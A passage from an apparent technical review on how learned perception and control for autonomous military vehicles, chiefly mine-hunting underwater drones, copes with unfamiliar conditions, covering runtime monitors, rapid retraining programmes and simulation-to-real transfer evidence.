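For each number of frames, raising the alarm level removed one false alarm and added one to six frames of delay. The best setting without false alarms took 0.66 seconds, during which a car at 97 kilometres per hour travels 18 metres.

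These results cover too little time to predict how often false alarms would occur on an AUV. A typical run lasted about seven seconds, so the 108 familiar runs add up to roughly 13 minutes. Even if one run in 1,000 produced a false alarm, a ten-hour dive would have about five, and each might send the vehicle to the surface.

### Assured Autonomy and the BlueROV2

DARPA funded this work through its Assured Autonomy programme, which also ran the taxiing test. For the undersea part, Northrop Grumman worked with Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania on an AUV that had to inspect a structure on the seabed without a map. DARPA reported in 2020 that the teams had integrated their software into a demonstration AUV and that learning greatly reduced the time and energy the mission took. It gave no detection rates and did not say whether the AUV had run in the water.

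The most detailed results come from Vanderbilt's simulated BlueROV2. Once a second, a small neural network uses the commands to the six thrusters, their measured rotation speeds and the commanded heading change to choose one of 22 answers, which cover normal operation and various thruster faults. A conformal monitor computes a p-value for every possible answer. If the chosen answer has a p-value of 0.60 and the next best has 0.05, the choice is well supported, but if both have 0.50, the data fit both equally well. The software combines these values into one score and ignores the network's answer if the score is too low.

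Stojcsics and colleagues trained the network and its monitor on data from 349 simulated runs, then tested them on missions with sharper turns. The network alone gave the right answer 84.05% of the time. With the monitor, they report a recall of 98.37%, an accuracy of 93.85% and a rejection rate of 12.54%. The recall could easily pass for the share of faults detected, but the three figures fit together if it means the share of the network's correct answers that the monitor accepted. On that reading, 10,000 answers divide as follows:

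| Network's answer | Monitor accepted | Monitor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8,268 | 137 |
| Wrong | 478 | 1,117 |

The monitor therefore caught about 70% of the wrong answers and rejected 1.6% of the correct ones. The paper gives no separate rate for false reports of a fault. Vanderbilt University's project page, *BlueROV2 Autonomy*, says a later monitor eliminated most of these false reports, but gives no figure.

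In simulation, 27 of 60 missions with a weakened thruster failed without the system, compared with 6 of 60 when the complete system diagnosed the fault and adjusted the thrusters. The adjustment came an average of 2.42 seconds after the fault. No missions used the network without its monitor, so the monitor's share of the improvement is unknown. The test included only types of fault that the network had trained on, so it tested diagnosis more than detection of unfamiliar conditions.

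All of these results come from simulated missions between fixed waypoints, not from pipe following. Stojcsics and colleagues left work on the physical BlueROV2 for the future. The project page describes the software as ready for the real vehicle but shows only simulated runs.

### Unfamiliar conditions that are harmless

Critics object that an unfamiliar input may be harmless. In one of the ordinary driving runs, an unexpected speed-limit sign lowered the p-values although the car was in no danger. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) examined this problem using a simulated cart that balances a pole. They trained a small network to move the cart, then changed the strength of gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings the motion became very unlike the training data, yet the network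 kept the pole within 12 degrees of vertical. It coped well with changes in mass and less well with stronger gravity. Each run lasted at most 20 steps, so the tests could have missed slower failures.

The reverse error, failing to flag a familiar input that the network gets wrong, matters more for safety. Ferreira and colleagues note that familiar inputs can also be dangerous, since even the best networks make mistakes on data like their training data. A monitor that measures only unfamiliarity would miss those mistakes.

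Lin and colleagues propose predicting danger directly. Their monitor forecasts the vehicle's path and calculates how close it will come to breaking a safety limit. It also puts a margin of error around each forecast, and adjusts it with the rule

new δ = old δ + γ × (target error rate − e)

where e is 1 if the last margin failed to contain the true result and 0 if it succeeded. A smaller δ produces a wider margin. With a target of 10% and γ at 0.05, one failure lowers δ by 0.045 and one success raises it by 0.005, so nine successes balance one failure.

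This rule keeps the long-run error rate close to the target whatever the conditions. If δ starts at 0.1, the difference between the two rates after T forecasts is at most 19 ÷ T, which is 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts but 19 points after 100. At 20 forecasts a second, 100 forecasts take five seconds, so the guarantee is weakest just after a sudden change. The method also assumes perfect knowledge of the vehicle's state, the map and any obstacles, which an AUV in murky water does not have.

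Several undersea projects measure danger in similar ways, all in simulation. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), a vehicle following a pipe counts as safe if it will stay 10 to 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds, which keeps the pipe within sonar range. *ReSonAte* (2021) continuously estimates how likely a BlueROV2 is to collide with something. Vanderbilt's software calculates where the vehicle could go next, and if the commanded heading leads to an obstacle, the software orders an emergency stop and then a straight ascent. These checks can let a vehicle continue when conditions are unfamiliar but harmless, but they depend on sensors and models that unfamiliar conditions may also make unreliable.

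### Changes that single images do not show

A dynamics shift may leave every image looking normal. Kaur and colleagues give the example of a skidding car, whose camera may record an ordinary road in each frame even though the sequence of frames is wrong. A camera that freezes on one good image causes the same problem. Their detector plays short clips backwards, at double speed or in shuffled order, and a network predicts which change the detector made. The network learned this task on normal driving, so it tends to predict poorly when the original clip was abnormal.

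A new payload on an AUV may not show even in a sequence of images. To detect it, the monitor has to compare the vehicle's motion with the motion its commands should have produced, as adaptive controllers do. Hodge and colleagues describe monitors that learn the vehicle's normal response and raise an alarm when the actual response differs. The BlueROV2's fault network receives thruster speeds but not the vehicle's resulting motion, so it can detect a thruster that turns too slowly, but probably not a heavy weight on the hull or a steady current.

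### The monitor's own training data

The monitor also learns from limited data, and its guarantee on false alarms holds only on average over possible calibration sets. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) warns that a developer with an "unlucky" set can get systematically wrong results. With 199 independent calibration images and an alarm at p-values of 0.02 or less, about one developer in 20 would have an actual false-alarm rate above 3.8%, nearly double the intended 2%. More calibration images reduce this risk, but usable sonar images are scarce. With only 39, the lowest possible p-value is 1 ÷ 40, or 0.025, so no image could trigger the alarm.

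The guarantee also places no limit on missed detections. Hodge and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar object may share its texture or shape with familiar ones, so the scoring network may give it an ordinary score. A new type of mine that looks like a rock could get past the monitor for the same reason the recognition software misidentifies it.

### A threshold for giving up control

A developer still has to decide how unfamiliar conditions must be before the vehicle hands over. In *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, Sikar and Garcez (2024) propose a fixed limit beyond which an autonomous system must stop or hand control to a person. Their preferred measure compares the brightness of a new image with that of a training image. It calculates the share of each image's pixels at every brightness level, then adds up the smaller share from each level. The score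 ranges from 0 for distributions with no overlap to 1 for identical distributions.

Researchers trained networks to steer a car in a simple driving simulator, then made recorded images uniformly brighter or darker. On a scale of 0 to 255, they judged changes of up to 40 levels safe and found that steering became unreliable between 40 and 80. From this they derived a minimum overlap of 0.40, and they also proposed limits for two other measures of difference, 0.60 for relative entropy and 0.30 for the Bhattacharyya distance.

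The paper's data show how imprecise the overlap limit is. It lists 20 pairs of images, with the second image in each pair brightened by 40 levels in one comparison and darkened by 40 in another. In 14 of these 40 comparisons the overlap is below 0.40, so the rule would hand over control after a change the paper treats as safe. The rule does reject every listed change of 80 levels. Because the images were recordings, a steering error never affected the next image, so the experiment could not show when the car would leave the road.

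Brightness is also a poor guide to what an image contains. If a mine and a rock have the same mixture of bright and dark pixels, swapping them does not change the score. A submerged vehicle usually has no person to take over, so crossing the threshold would have to trigger one of the fallback actions instead.

Hodge and colleagues cover detection across a vehicle's whole life in a University of York review. They recommend setting a testable target, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a required detection rate. They warn against treating either rate as a measure of safety, since a system that works correctly 99% of the time can still fail dangerously in the remaining 1%. They want developers to trace how an error in one component affects the whole vehicle, and to combine several monitors that check the sensors, the model and its outputs. They also recommend that when a monitor finds a new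 situation, engineers investigate its cause and consider adding the data to the next round of training.

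## The view that models should be retrained quickly on field data

When a monitor on an AUV flags an unfamiliar seabed, the crew can keep the images and use them to train the next version of the model. Advocates of rapid retraining would organise the whole programme around this step, because they expect conditions to keep changing and doubt that any training set can cover them all in advance. Alex Campbell, who leads Navy work at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, told Bloomberg that the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii, and that an opponent's tactics and equipment change too.

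Some simple arithmetic shows why speed could matter so much. Suppose conditions change every C days and a new model arrives U days after each change, where U is less than C. The average detection rate is then

current rate − (U ÷ C) × (current rate − outdated rate)

A hypothetical model finds 90% of mines when it is up to date and 60% when it is not, and conditions change every 60 days. If updates take six days, the average is 87%. If they take six months, conditions change again before each update arrives, and the average stays at 60%. Broader initial training that raised the outdated rate to 75% would help less than the faster updates. But faster updates help only if the change lasts longer than the update takes. An AUV that crosses a river mouth halfway through a dive needs the right response within minutes, too soon for a six-day update.

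### The update cycle

The Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai* page describes one supplier's work for the Navy. It lists the stages that follow deployment: monitoring the model, retrieving data, retraining, preparing the new version for the vehicle's hardware, validating it and sending it back.

Retrieving data is slow under water. If an acoustic link carries 5 kilobits a second, a one-megabyte sonar image takes about 27 minutes to send. Most images therefore stay on the vehicle until it surfaces or the crew recovers it.

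Somebody then has to notice that performance has declined. Sailors can easily spot false alarms by looking at the flagged images and seeing harmless objects such as fish traps. But if they check only flagged images, they never see the mines that the software missed. They could check a random sample of the other images, but if one in 2,000 contains a missed mine, a sample of 500 has only a 22% chance of including any. Laying dummy mines at known positions gives a better estimate but takes more time on site. Software can also check for indirect signs of decline. Arize AI's tool, for example, groups similar data so that developers can spot new kinds of target.

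Next, people label the new images. They make more mistakes in poor visibility, which may be the condition that prompted the update.

Steering policies do not need such labelling, because the vehicle's log records each command and the motion that followed. Engineers can use the log to correct the simulator between dives. Several of the underwater policies described earlier trained in 20 minutes or less, so a crew might have a new one ready by morning. However, the naval programmes with public results retrain only recognition software.

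Before redeployment, engineers often compress a model to fit the vehicle's small computer. Compression can change some of the model's outputs, so they should test the compressed version. The Navy used to take its drones out of the water to install an update. According to Bloomberg, it now sends the new model remotely when a drone surfaces.

### Damage to earlier performance

Retraining can make a model worse in places where it used to work. If the latest examples all come from a new site, training on them can overwrite what the network learned at the old one. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting.

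Suppose that software gives each object a brightness score and calls it a mine if the score exceeds a threshold. On sand, harmless clutter scores 2 on average and mines score 6. On gravel, stronger echoes raise these averages to 6 and 10. Individual scores vary around each average with a standard deviation of 2, and training picks the threshold that makes the fewest errors on equal numbers of mines and clutter:

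| Training images | Threshold | Mines missed on sand | Clutter flagged on sand | Mines missed on gravel | Clutter flagged on gravel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand only | 4 | 16% | 16% | 0.1% | 84% |
| Gravel only | 8 | 84% | 0.1% | 16% | 16% |
| Both | 6 | 50% | 2% | 2% | 50% |

The original model is almost useless on gravel because it flags nearly everything. Retraining on gravel fixes that, but the model then misses 84% of the mines on sand. Training it on both seabeds is only a compromise, because it must use one threshold for both. A neural network can do better by learning to recognise the seabed from the background and judging the object accordingly. In this example, that would bring every error rate back to 16%. But the network can learn this only if it is trained on both seabeds.

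The usual remedy for forgetting is to mix old images with new ones, as de Bodinat and colleagues did when they retrained a sonar model during simulated missions. A navy can do this only if it keeps the old images and their labels. It also helps to know which data went into each version, and Chen's slides include a record of each model's lineage among the Navy's tools. Keeping a separate model for each region avoids forgetting, but someone has to choose the right model before launch, and a long mission may cross from one region into another.

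Each update also raises the question of retesting, because the new version is a different function and may fail where the old one succeeded. Small tests can easily miss the difference. Suppose the old version found 27 of 30 mines in stored images from sandy sites, and the new version's true detection rate on such images has fallen to 80%. The new version still has about a 12% chance of finding at least 27. If weekly updates each lowered the detection rate by half a percentage point, this test would be far too small to detect any single loss, but the losses would add up to 26 points in a year. Developers should therefore compare each new version with much older ones as well as with the last.

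### Project AMMO

Project AMMO is the best-known attempt to speed up this cycle under water. The US Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit began it in 2022 to maintain the mine-detection models on undersea drones. Verdict (2024) reports that the Navy was worried about models that were inaccurate and slow to adapt to enemy action or changing environments. Five companies each built part of the system, and all five parts were in use by April 2024.

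The Defense Innovation Unit says the time needed to update a model fell from six months to a few days. Major Nick Ksiazek, who led the project, gave Bloomberg a similar figure of less than a week. *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs*, by Domino Data Lab, one of the suppliers, reports that retraining fell from 12 months to 6 days and deployment to the vehicles from 6 months to 6 days. It is unclear whether these two periods overlap, or whether any of the figures include the time needed to collect and label images. The officials' figures are the better guide, and even on the least favourable reading, turnaround became much faster.

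Retraining models faster does not necessarily make them better at finding mines, however. Neither the Navy nor the Defense Innovation Unit appears to have published a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for the updated models. Commander Shaun Lieb said that the project had improved the Navy's ability to detect targets in a complex undersea environment, but Verdict's report of his statement includes no measurement.

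Besides the halved search time, Campbell told Bloomberg that missions had become two days shorter and used ten fewer sailors. These savings are useful, but they probably come mainly from having software do the first review of the images. A model that was never retrained could save the same labour at a familiar site. To measure the value of retraining, the Navy would need to compare the old and new versions of the model on the same images from a new site, and then on images from the old site.

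The Navy has nevertheless kept expanding the project. The original contracts were capped at a combined $7.5 million. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) describes a further award to Domino. By then, the work was extending beyond mines. Stone's *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026) reports that the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million in April 2026. The software under this contract covers cameras as well as side-scan sonar, and lets the Navy track how different models perform in the field and send out corrections. The growth in spending suggests that officials are satisfied with the results, though they may be paying mostly for speed.

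The 2026 contract came as the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, told Stone that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the strait in a week rather than a year. The move was hypothetical, and the Navy had no immediate comment. Such a move would change the mines, the seabed and the water at once. A week might be enough to train a model on images of Iranian mines in the Gulf, but the Navy would first need those images. Without them, it would have to search the strait with the Baltic model, use simulated images or rely on sailors.

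### The sonar trial at RIMPAC 2026

A trial near Hawaii in July 2026, during the multinational naval exercise Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC), reduced retraining to minutes. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that it and the US Navy had used the trial to demonstrate SensorMAX, software that helps aircrews recognise submarines by sound.

Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026) describes a trial that used two MH-60R helicopters rather than undersea vehicles. The helicopters dropped sonobuoys, which are floating listening devices, and Lockheed Martin's AI system, SensorMAX, analysed the sounds they picked up. When operators identified a new target, they labelled its noise, retrained the model on the ground and sent a small update to the helicopter over an encrypted radio link. Each round of retraining took less than five minutes, according to Lockheed Martin.

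The company disclosed how the process worked and how fast it was, but Naval Today gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or number of new sounds. It mentions no check that the updated model still recognised the earlier sounds, and does not say whether the five minutes allowed for one. Peck (2026), in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*, attributes the retraining claims to the company's release. Fabey, in *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*, quotes a Lockheed Martin engineer who said the system did better than expected at "initial identification". If he meant identification before any retraining, the remark is not evidence that retraining helped.

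Even a high detection rate might not show that the model had learned something general. If operators record a submarine in the morning, retrain the model on the recording and detect the same submarine in the afternoon, they have shown only that the model can recognise that vessel again in much the same water. They would also need to test it on a different vessel of the same class, or on the same vessel in another season.

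The trial does show that a short update cycle is practical when the equipment has a good radio link and people are available to label the data. A submerged AUV has neither. Sending a 20-megabyte compressed model over the same 5-kilobit-per-second acoustic link would take about nine hours. Sending only the weights that had changed could cut that time considerably, but the images would still have to reach a person for labeling first.

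### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides much more experience of learned perception outside test conditions, nearly all of it in the air. Developers there have adopted rapid retraining partly out of necessity. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which the US research institute CSIS based on dozens of interviews, describes a preference for small models trained on small datasets. These models run on cheap chips, and developers can retrain them quickly as the battlefield changes. The data come from companies' own operations, social media and the Ministry of Defence, which can let companies train on selected military data in a protected environment.

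Quick updates had not made the technology dependable by the middle of 2025. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), published that June, found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used drones with AI or machine learning at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer, who had tested machine vision for almost two years, called it "raw" and said it worked "mediocrely" on the small drones used near the front. It usually worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian drone lock onto an armoured vehicle, then turn away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. One clip cannot show how often this happened, but the institute also reports wider problems with that drone's automatic mode.

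These failures had several causes, and retraining can address only some of them:

- **Weather:** CSIS mentions sensors that malfunction in harsh conditions. New training data can help a model read a hazy image, but not repair a sensor.
- **Camera limits:** The manufacturer said that the cameras on small drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. If a distant object covers only a few pixels, the image may not contain enough information for any model.
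- **Movement:** Drones had trouble following moving targets. Better tracking software might help, and so might training on more footage of movement.
- **Jamming:** Jamming cuts the radio link to the operator without changing the scene in front of the camera. It was a main reason for adopting machine vision, because a drone with it can continue after losing contact.
- **Concealment:** CSIS reports both that drones struggle to track camouflaged targets and that the software can see through some camouflage and decoys. Retraining is most useful here, since each new disguise supplies new examples, but the opponent can change the disguise again.

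The causes also interact. A drone whose camera recognises objects only at short range depends on its operator for more of the flight, so there is more time for jamming to interrupt it. Both armies turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect. The cable solved the communication problem without any learning, and a Ukrainian company commander said his side was concentrating on these drones.

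CSIS gives a more favourable figure, reporting from its interviews that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Much of that gain probably comes from no longer needing a steady radio link and a skilled pilot, so it is weak evidence that the models recognise unfamiliar scenes. Many interviewees worked for the manufacturers. CSIS does not compare the same model before and after an update, which would best support the case for retraining.

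*Mapping the MilTech War*, a February 2026 study by Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues for the French Institute of International Relations, calls the spread of machine learning in 2025 a strategic "game-changer". It also found that most uses at the front were narrow, such as correcting a route or tracking an object, and that people still made the lethal decisions. The study argues that limits in communication and reliability made small teams of people and machines more practical than autonomous swarms. Ground vehicles remained experimental. The change since the June 2025 assessment seems to be wider use of particular functions rather than dependable operation in all conditions.

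Navies should be cautious about applying this experience under water. An aerial drone usually sends live video to its operator, so the footage can survive even if the drone crashes. Ukraine also has software that gathers and analyses video from across its forces, which the Institute for the Study of War considers an advantage for training. An AUV sends back almost nothing during a dive, and there are far fewer AUVs than aerial drones. CSIS names extending these methods to ground, sea and undersea vehicles as one of the two main challenges ahead.

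### Failures that leave no data

Retraining begins only after a model has met the new conditions, and its first failure there may already cause serious harm. If a mine-hunting AUV misses a mine in a shipping lane, a ship may hit it. Even if the crew notices the problem at once, during a six-day update they must either stop searching, which delays the clearance, or continue with the old model. Suppose they search one area a day, each containing ten mines, and the old model finds 60% of them instead of 90%. Over the six days, they would miss 18 more mines than they would with an up-to-date model.

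A lost vehicle may provide no data at all. In 2026 Iran captured a Dive-LD, a large undersea drone made by the US company Anduril, near the Strait of Hormuz. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’* cites a source at US Central Command who said it had been malfunctioning well before then. In Baird Maritime's *Iran says it captured US underwater drone; Pentagon cites glitch*, a Pentagon spokesperson describes it as an older model that had broken down more than a day earlier. The statement gives no cause, and there is no particular reason to blame a learned component. But after the capture, Anduril could study only the data the drone had already transmitted.

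Losses also distort the data that do come back. Suppose a fleet makes 100 dives, 20 of them in strong currents, and loses the vehicle on 10 of those 20 dives and on none of the others. Of the 90 dives with recordings, only 10, or 11%, took place in strong currents, and the vehicle coped in all 10. A policy retrained on the recordings would learn little about the situations in which vehicles were lost, and the engineers might conclude that strong currents were rarer and safer than they are.

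A navy can reduce these problems by using some dives to collect data. It can survey a new area and have sailors check all the images before it relies on the model there, and it can lay dummy mines to measure what the model misses. It can also program each vehicle to store the images that trigger its monitor and to send a short summary whenever it surfaces. Data from one recovered vehicle can then improve the model for the whole fleet. Engineers have to simulate the missing examples for conditions that vehicles do not survive.

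## Does success in simulation predict success on the vehicle?

Simulated examples can replace missing field data only if the simulator reproduces the failures that matter. The trials on CUREE and the BlueROV2 show that a policy trained entirely in simulation can work on a real vehicle. But a developer choosing between twenty policies, or deciding whether one is safe beside a harbour wall, also needs simulated scores that rank the policies correctly and predict failures.

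The six views depend to different degrees on whether success in simulation predicts success on the vehicle. Randomisation needs only one policy that works on the real vehicle. Engineers who put the physics first also expect a better simulator to help them choose policies and reject bad ones. Those who favour monitors or rapid retraining assume that simulation will always miss some failures, as it did with the *CORL-AUV* coast-down policy, which the team expected to work but which reached no waypoints.

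### Measuring predictive value

To test whether simulation ranks policies correctly, a researcher scores several policies in simulation and on the vehicle, then compares the two orders. Spearman's rank correlation expresses the agreement as one number:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of policies and d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0.

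A correct ranking is different from an accurate score. In this invented example, five policies have the same simulated success rates but two possible sets of results on the vehicle:

| Policy | Simulation | Vehicle, case 1 | Vehicle, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 40% |
| B | 90% | 55% | 88% |
| C | 85% | 50% | 84% |
| D | 80% | 45% | 79% |
| E | 75% | 40% | 74% |

In case 1, the simulator overstates every score by 35 points, but ρ is 1 and the developer picks the best policy. In case 2, the average error is 12 points, but ρ is 0 and the developer picks the worst policy. The second case can easily happen in practice, because training searches for high simulated scores and may find a policy that exploits a mistake in the simulator.

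The number of policies matters too. If simulation has no predictive value, it will still put two policies in the right order half the time. With n policies, the rank correlation ρ will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √(n − 1), which is 0.5 for five policies and 0.23 for twenty. The policies also need to differ in quality. If a team takes only its three best to sea, with simulated scores of 94%, 95% and 96%, small variations in the weather can decide their order.

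Researchers can also compare sensor readings, which requires only one policy. They estimate how often each reading occurs in simulation, P, and on the vehicle, Q, and average the two to get M. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then

½ × sum of P ln(P ÷ M) + ½ × sum of Q ln(Q ÷ M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between simulated and real readings is 0 when their distributions are identical and 0.69 when they do not overlap. If a simulated drone always faces north while the real one faces north half the time and south the other half, the divergence in heading is 0.22. The measure can show which readings differ, but not whether the difference affects the task. It also does not account for the order of the readings, so it could miss a delay.

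### The X-62A fighter

The best-known military transfer from simulation took place on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses as a flying test bed. The work began with DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated dogfighting competition that ended in August 2020 when the winning program beat an experienced F-16 pilot. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) describe their runner-up, built at Lockheed Martin, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. It beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0. The simulator had a detailed F-16 flight model, but it gave each program its opponent's position, velocity and attitude with no sensor noise, so the results measured tactics with perfect information.

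The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that software from two programmes flew the X-62A 12 times in 16 days in December 2022. The aircraft was now real, but the opponents and weapons were still simulated. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), programme manager Ryan Hefron reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He does not say what they were. According to the laboratory, engineers could update the software with flight data and fly the new version within hours.

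In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot instead of a computer-controlled opponent. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), published by the Air Force wing at the base, reports that the two aircraft passed within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to disconnect the software during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the software could fly the aircraft safely in those engagements, but not that simulated win rates carry over to real flight, because officials withheld the results. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that Hefron acknowledged remaining gaps between simulated and real tests.

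The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of code over 21 flights, and The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes nearly daily reprogramming. By September the software had therefore benefited from months of flight experience, so its success is weak evidence of how well the original version would have done.

Lockheed Martin's later missile-evasion trials, called Have Remy, aimed to show that software trained in simplified, randomised simulations could work in live flight, according to Aerospace America. The trials used a simulated missile warning, Defense One (2026) reports, so they tested the aircraft's response but not its ability to detect or escape a real missile.

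Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (February 2026) reports billions of simulated missions, more than 100 test points in flight and "robust sim-to-real transfer". It gives no evasion rate for simulation or flight. Lockheed Martin's engineers recreated the aircraft's behaviour in simulation and prepared updates within hours. The Aviationist points out that the release leaves the order of training and flights unclear. Readers cannot tell how well the simulation predicted the flights and how much engineers corrected it afterwards to match them.

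The next trials replaced simulated target data with a real sensor. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes eight flights in which the X-62A used an infrared sensor to track a live T-38 jet and completed 27 intercepts. This is a harder test of transfer from simulation, but the company does not say how many intercepts it attempted or what success rate it had expected.

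All these results come from the organisations that built, funded or flew the software, or from journalists reporting their statements. The Air Force may well have the data for a ranking test. The commandant of its test pilot school told Defense One that crews could switch between versions of the same agent in the air, which would let them compare several versions on one flight.

### A surface vessel with a slow motor controller

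Researchers working with smaller vehicles have published scores for the same trials in simulation and on the real vehicle, which the fighter programmes withhold. Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, tested a 1.35-metre twin-hulled boat that collects floating bottles by driving over them. They trained its policy in one simulator, then ran the same 210 trials, with 15 targets in each of 14 conditions, in a second simulator and on the water. The boat succeeded if it came within 15 centimetres of the target on its first pass.

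In these trials, the researchers gave the boat programmed targets, passed them through a mathematical model of its camera, and added errors of known size, so that failures of image recognition would not hide failures of control.

Their main discovery concerned the boat's motor controller, which limits how quickly a thruster command can change. A switch from full reverse to full forward takes up to two seconds. The researchers found the limit by measuring the signals sent to the motors. They trained one policy with the limit in the simulator and another without it, then tested both with the limit in place. The table shows some of the results, with effort as the total thruster command per metre of distance to the target:

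| Condition | Successes in simulation | Successes on the water | Effort in simulation | Effort on the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 32.5 | 32.9 |
| Limit left out of training | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 58.5 | 64.4 |
| Limit left out, position data delayed | 10 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 60.4 | 64.0 |
| Right thruster at half command | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 52.2 | 53.1 |
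| Payload 20 cm off centre | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 39.1 | 42.1 |
| Camera error of up to 50 pixels | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 32.5 | 33.6 |

The policy trained without the limit swung from side to side and used almost twice the effort. Camera errors five times the size of those seen in practice barely mattered. Batista and colleagues conclude that developers of similar vessels should model the actuators accurately before making the sensor noise more realistic.

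That advice suits this task, but it may not apply to others. An error of a few pixels can shift a target's estimated position by about a metre when the target is 6 metres away, but by less than 10 centimetres within 2 metres, so the boat's information improves as it approaches. A vehicle that has to stay 6 metres from a wall doesn't get this improvement. The comparison is also uneven because it sets an error in the simulator against a disturbance during use. The researchers left the rate limit out of training, but they never trained a policy without sensor noise.

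The second simulator predicted results on the water well. The boat failed 11 of its 210 trials on the water, and 10 of those failures came in the two conditions that also produced failures in simulation. The published averages for effort across the 14 conditions give a rank correlation of 0.95 between simulation and water. But ranking conditions is easier than ranking policies, since anyone would expect a boat with a weak thruster to work harder. The study compared only two policies, and simulation put them in the right order. The researchers had trained five versions of the main policy from different random seeds. All five performed about equally in simulation, but the researchers tested only one on the water. Trials of the other four would have shown whether policies with equal scores in simulation also perform equally on the water.

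The forecast also depended on a measurement from the real boat, because a simulator without the rate limit could not have shown the swinging, however many trials the researchers ran.

The complete system had a different weakness. In simulation the boat collected all 100 targets, but on the water, using its camera, it collected 35 of 40 bottles without help. Batista and colleagues attribute the manual recoveries to wind pushing bottles out of the search area. The simulated targets did not move, so good control scores did not reflect this problem.

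### An aircraft that chased virtual targets

In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026), a 2.9-kilogram aircraft used a camera to find another aircraft, and a policy commanded its throttle and control surfaces. When early attempts failed, the researchers also could not tell whether the policy had steered badly or the camera software had lost the target.

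They therefore wrote a program that calculated where an imaginary aircraft at known coordinates would appear in the camera image. It sent that position to the same filter that handled real detections. If the aircraft missed a virtual target, the image detector could not be the cause. The researchers began with a stationary virtual target, then made it move, and finally used a real aircraft:

| Target | Attempts | Successful interceptions |
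|---|---|---|
| Stationary virtual target | 6 | 5 |
| Moving virtual target | 8 | 4 |
| Real aircraft | 6 | 3 |

The success rates are not directly comparable. For the moving virtual target, success meant passing within 3 metres, as in simulation. When the target was a real aircraft, the pilots took over to avoid a collision. The target's flight log was corrupted, so the distances for the three successful approaches were estimated from video frames at 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres. In the last two, the aircraft probably came closer after the frames used.

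The flight tests exposed two differences between simulation and flight that were unrelated to aerodynamics. In earlier flights the policy received telemetry 10 to 20 times a second, compared with 40 to 50 in training. An aircraft flying at 25 metres per second travels 2.5 metres between updates at 10 a second, but only about half a metre at the training rate. An earlier version of the policy also received the time since the engagement began. In training this clock restarted with each attempt, but in flight the software ran continuously, so the time grew far beyond the range the policy had trained on. The researchers matched the telemetry rates in training and flight and removed the clock.

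Testing against virtual targets could not expose every perception fault. In its first attempt against a real aircraft, the interceptor chased something else, perhaps a bird. The training simulation had included missed detections but no false detections.

After the flights, the researchers found that an error in the simulator had made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. The policy had worked anyway, perhaps because training had varied the aircraft's parameters by up to 30%. This supports randomisation, but it also means that a successful flight does not prove that the simulator was accurate.

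The study offers little evidence on whether rankings in simulation hold in flight. Van Hamersveld and colleagues trained more than 120 policies and report on the one that succeeded in flight. In simulation, this policy beat two conventional guidance methods under most conditions, but the team never flew those methods. Also in simulation, approaches from behind succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 47% for approaches at 45 degrees. The real flights included too few approaches from each direction to check this difference.

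### A drone that turned to face its waypoints

*Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2024) used sensor distributions to look for the cause of a gap between simulation and real flight. The policy helped an eight-rotor drone resist wind by adjusting the velocities that a conventional controller requested. The drone made five flights at one site in Massachusetts. The researchers estimated the wind from the drone's drift, then repeated the flights in simulation with that estimated wind.

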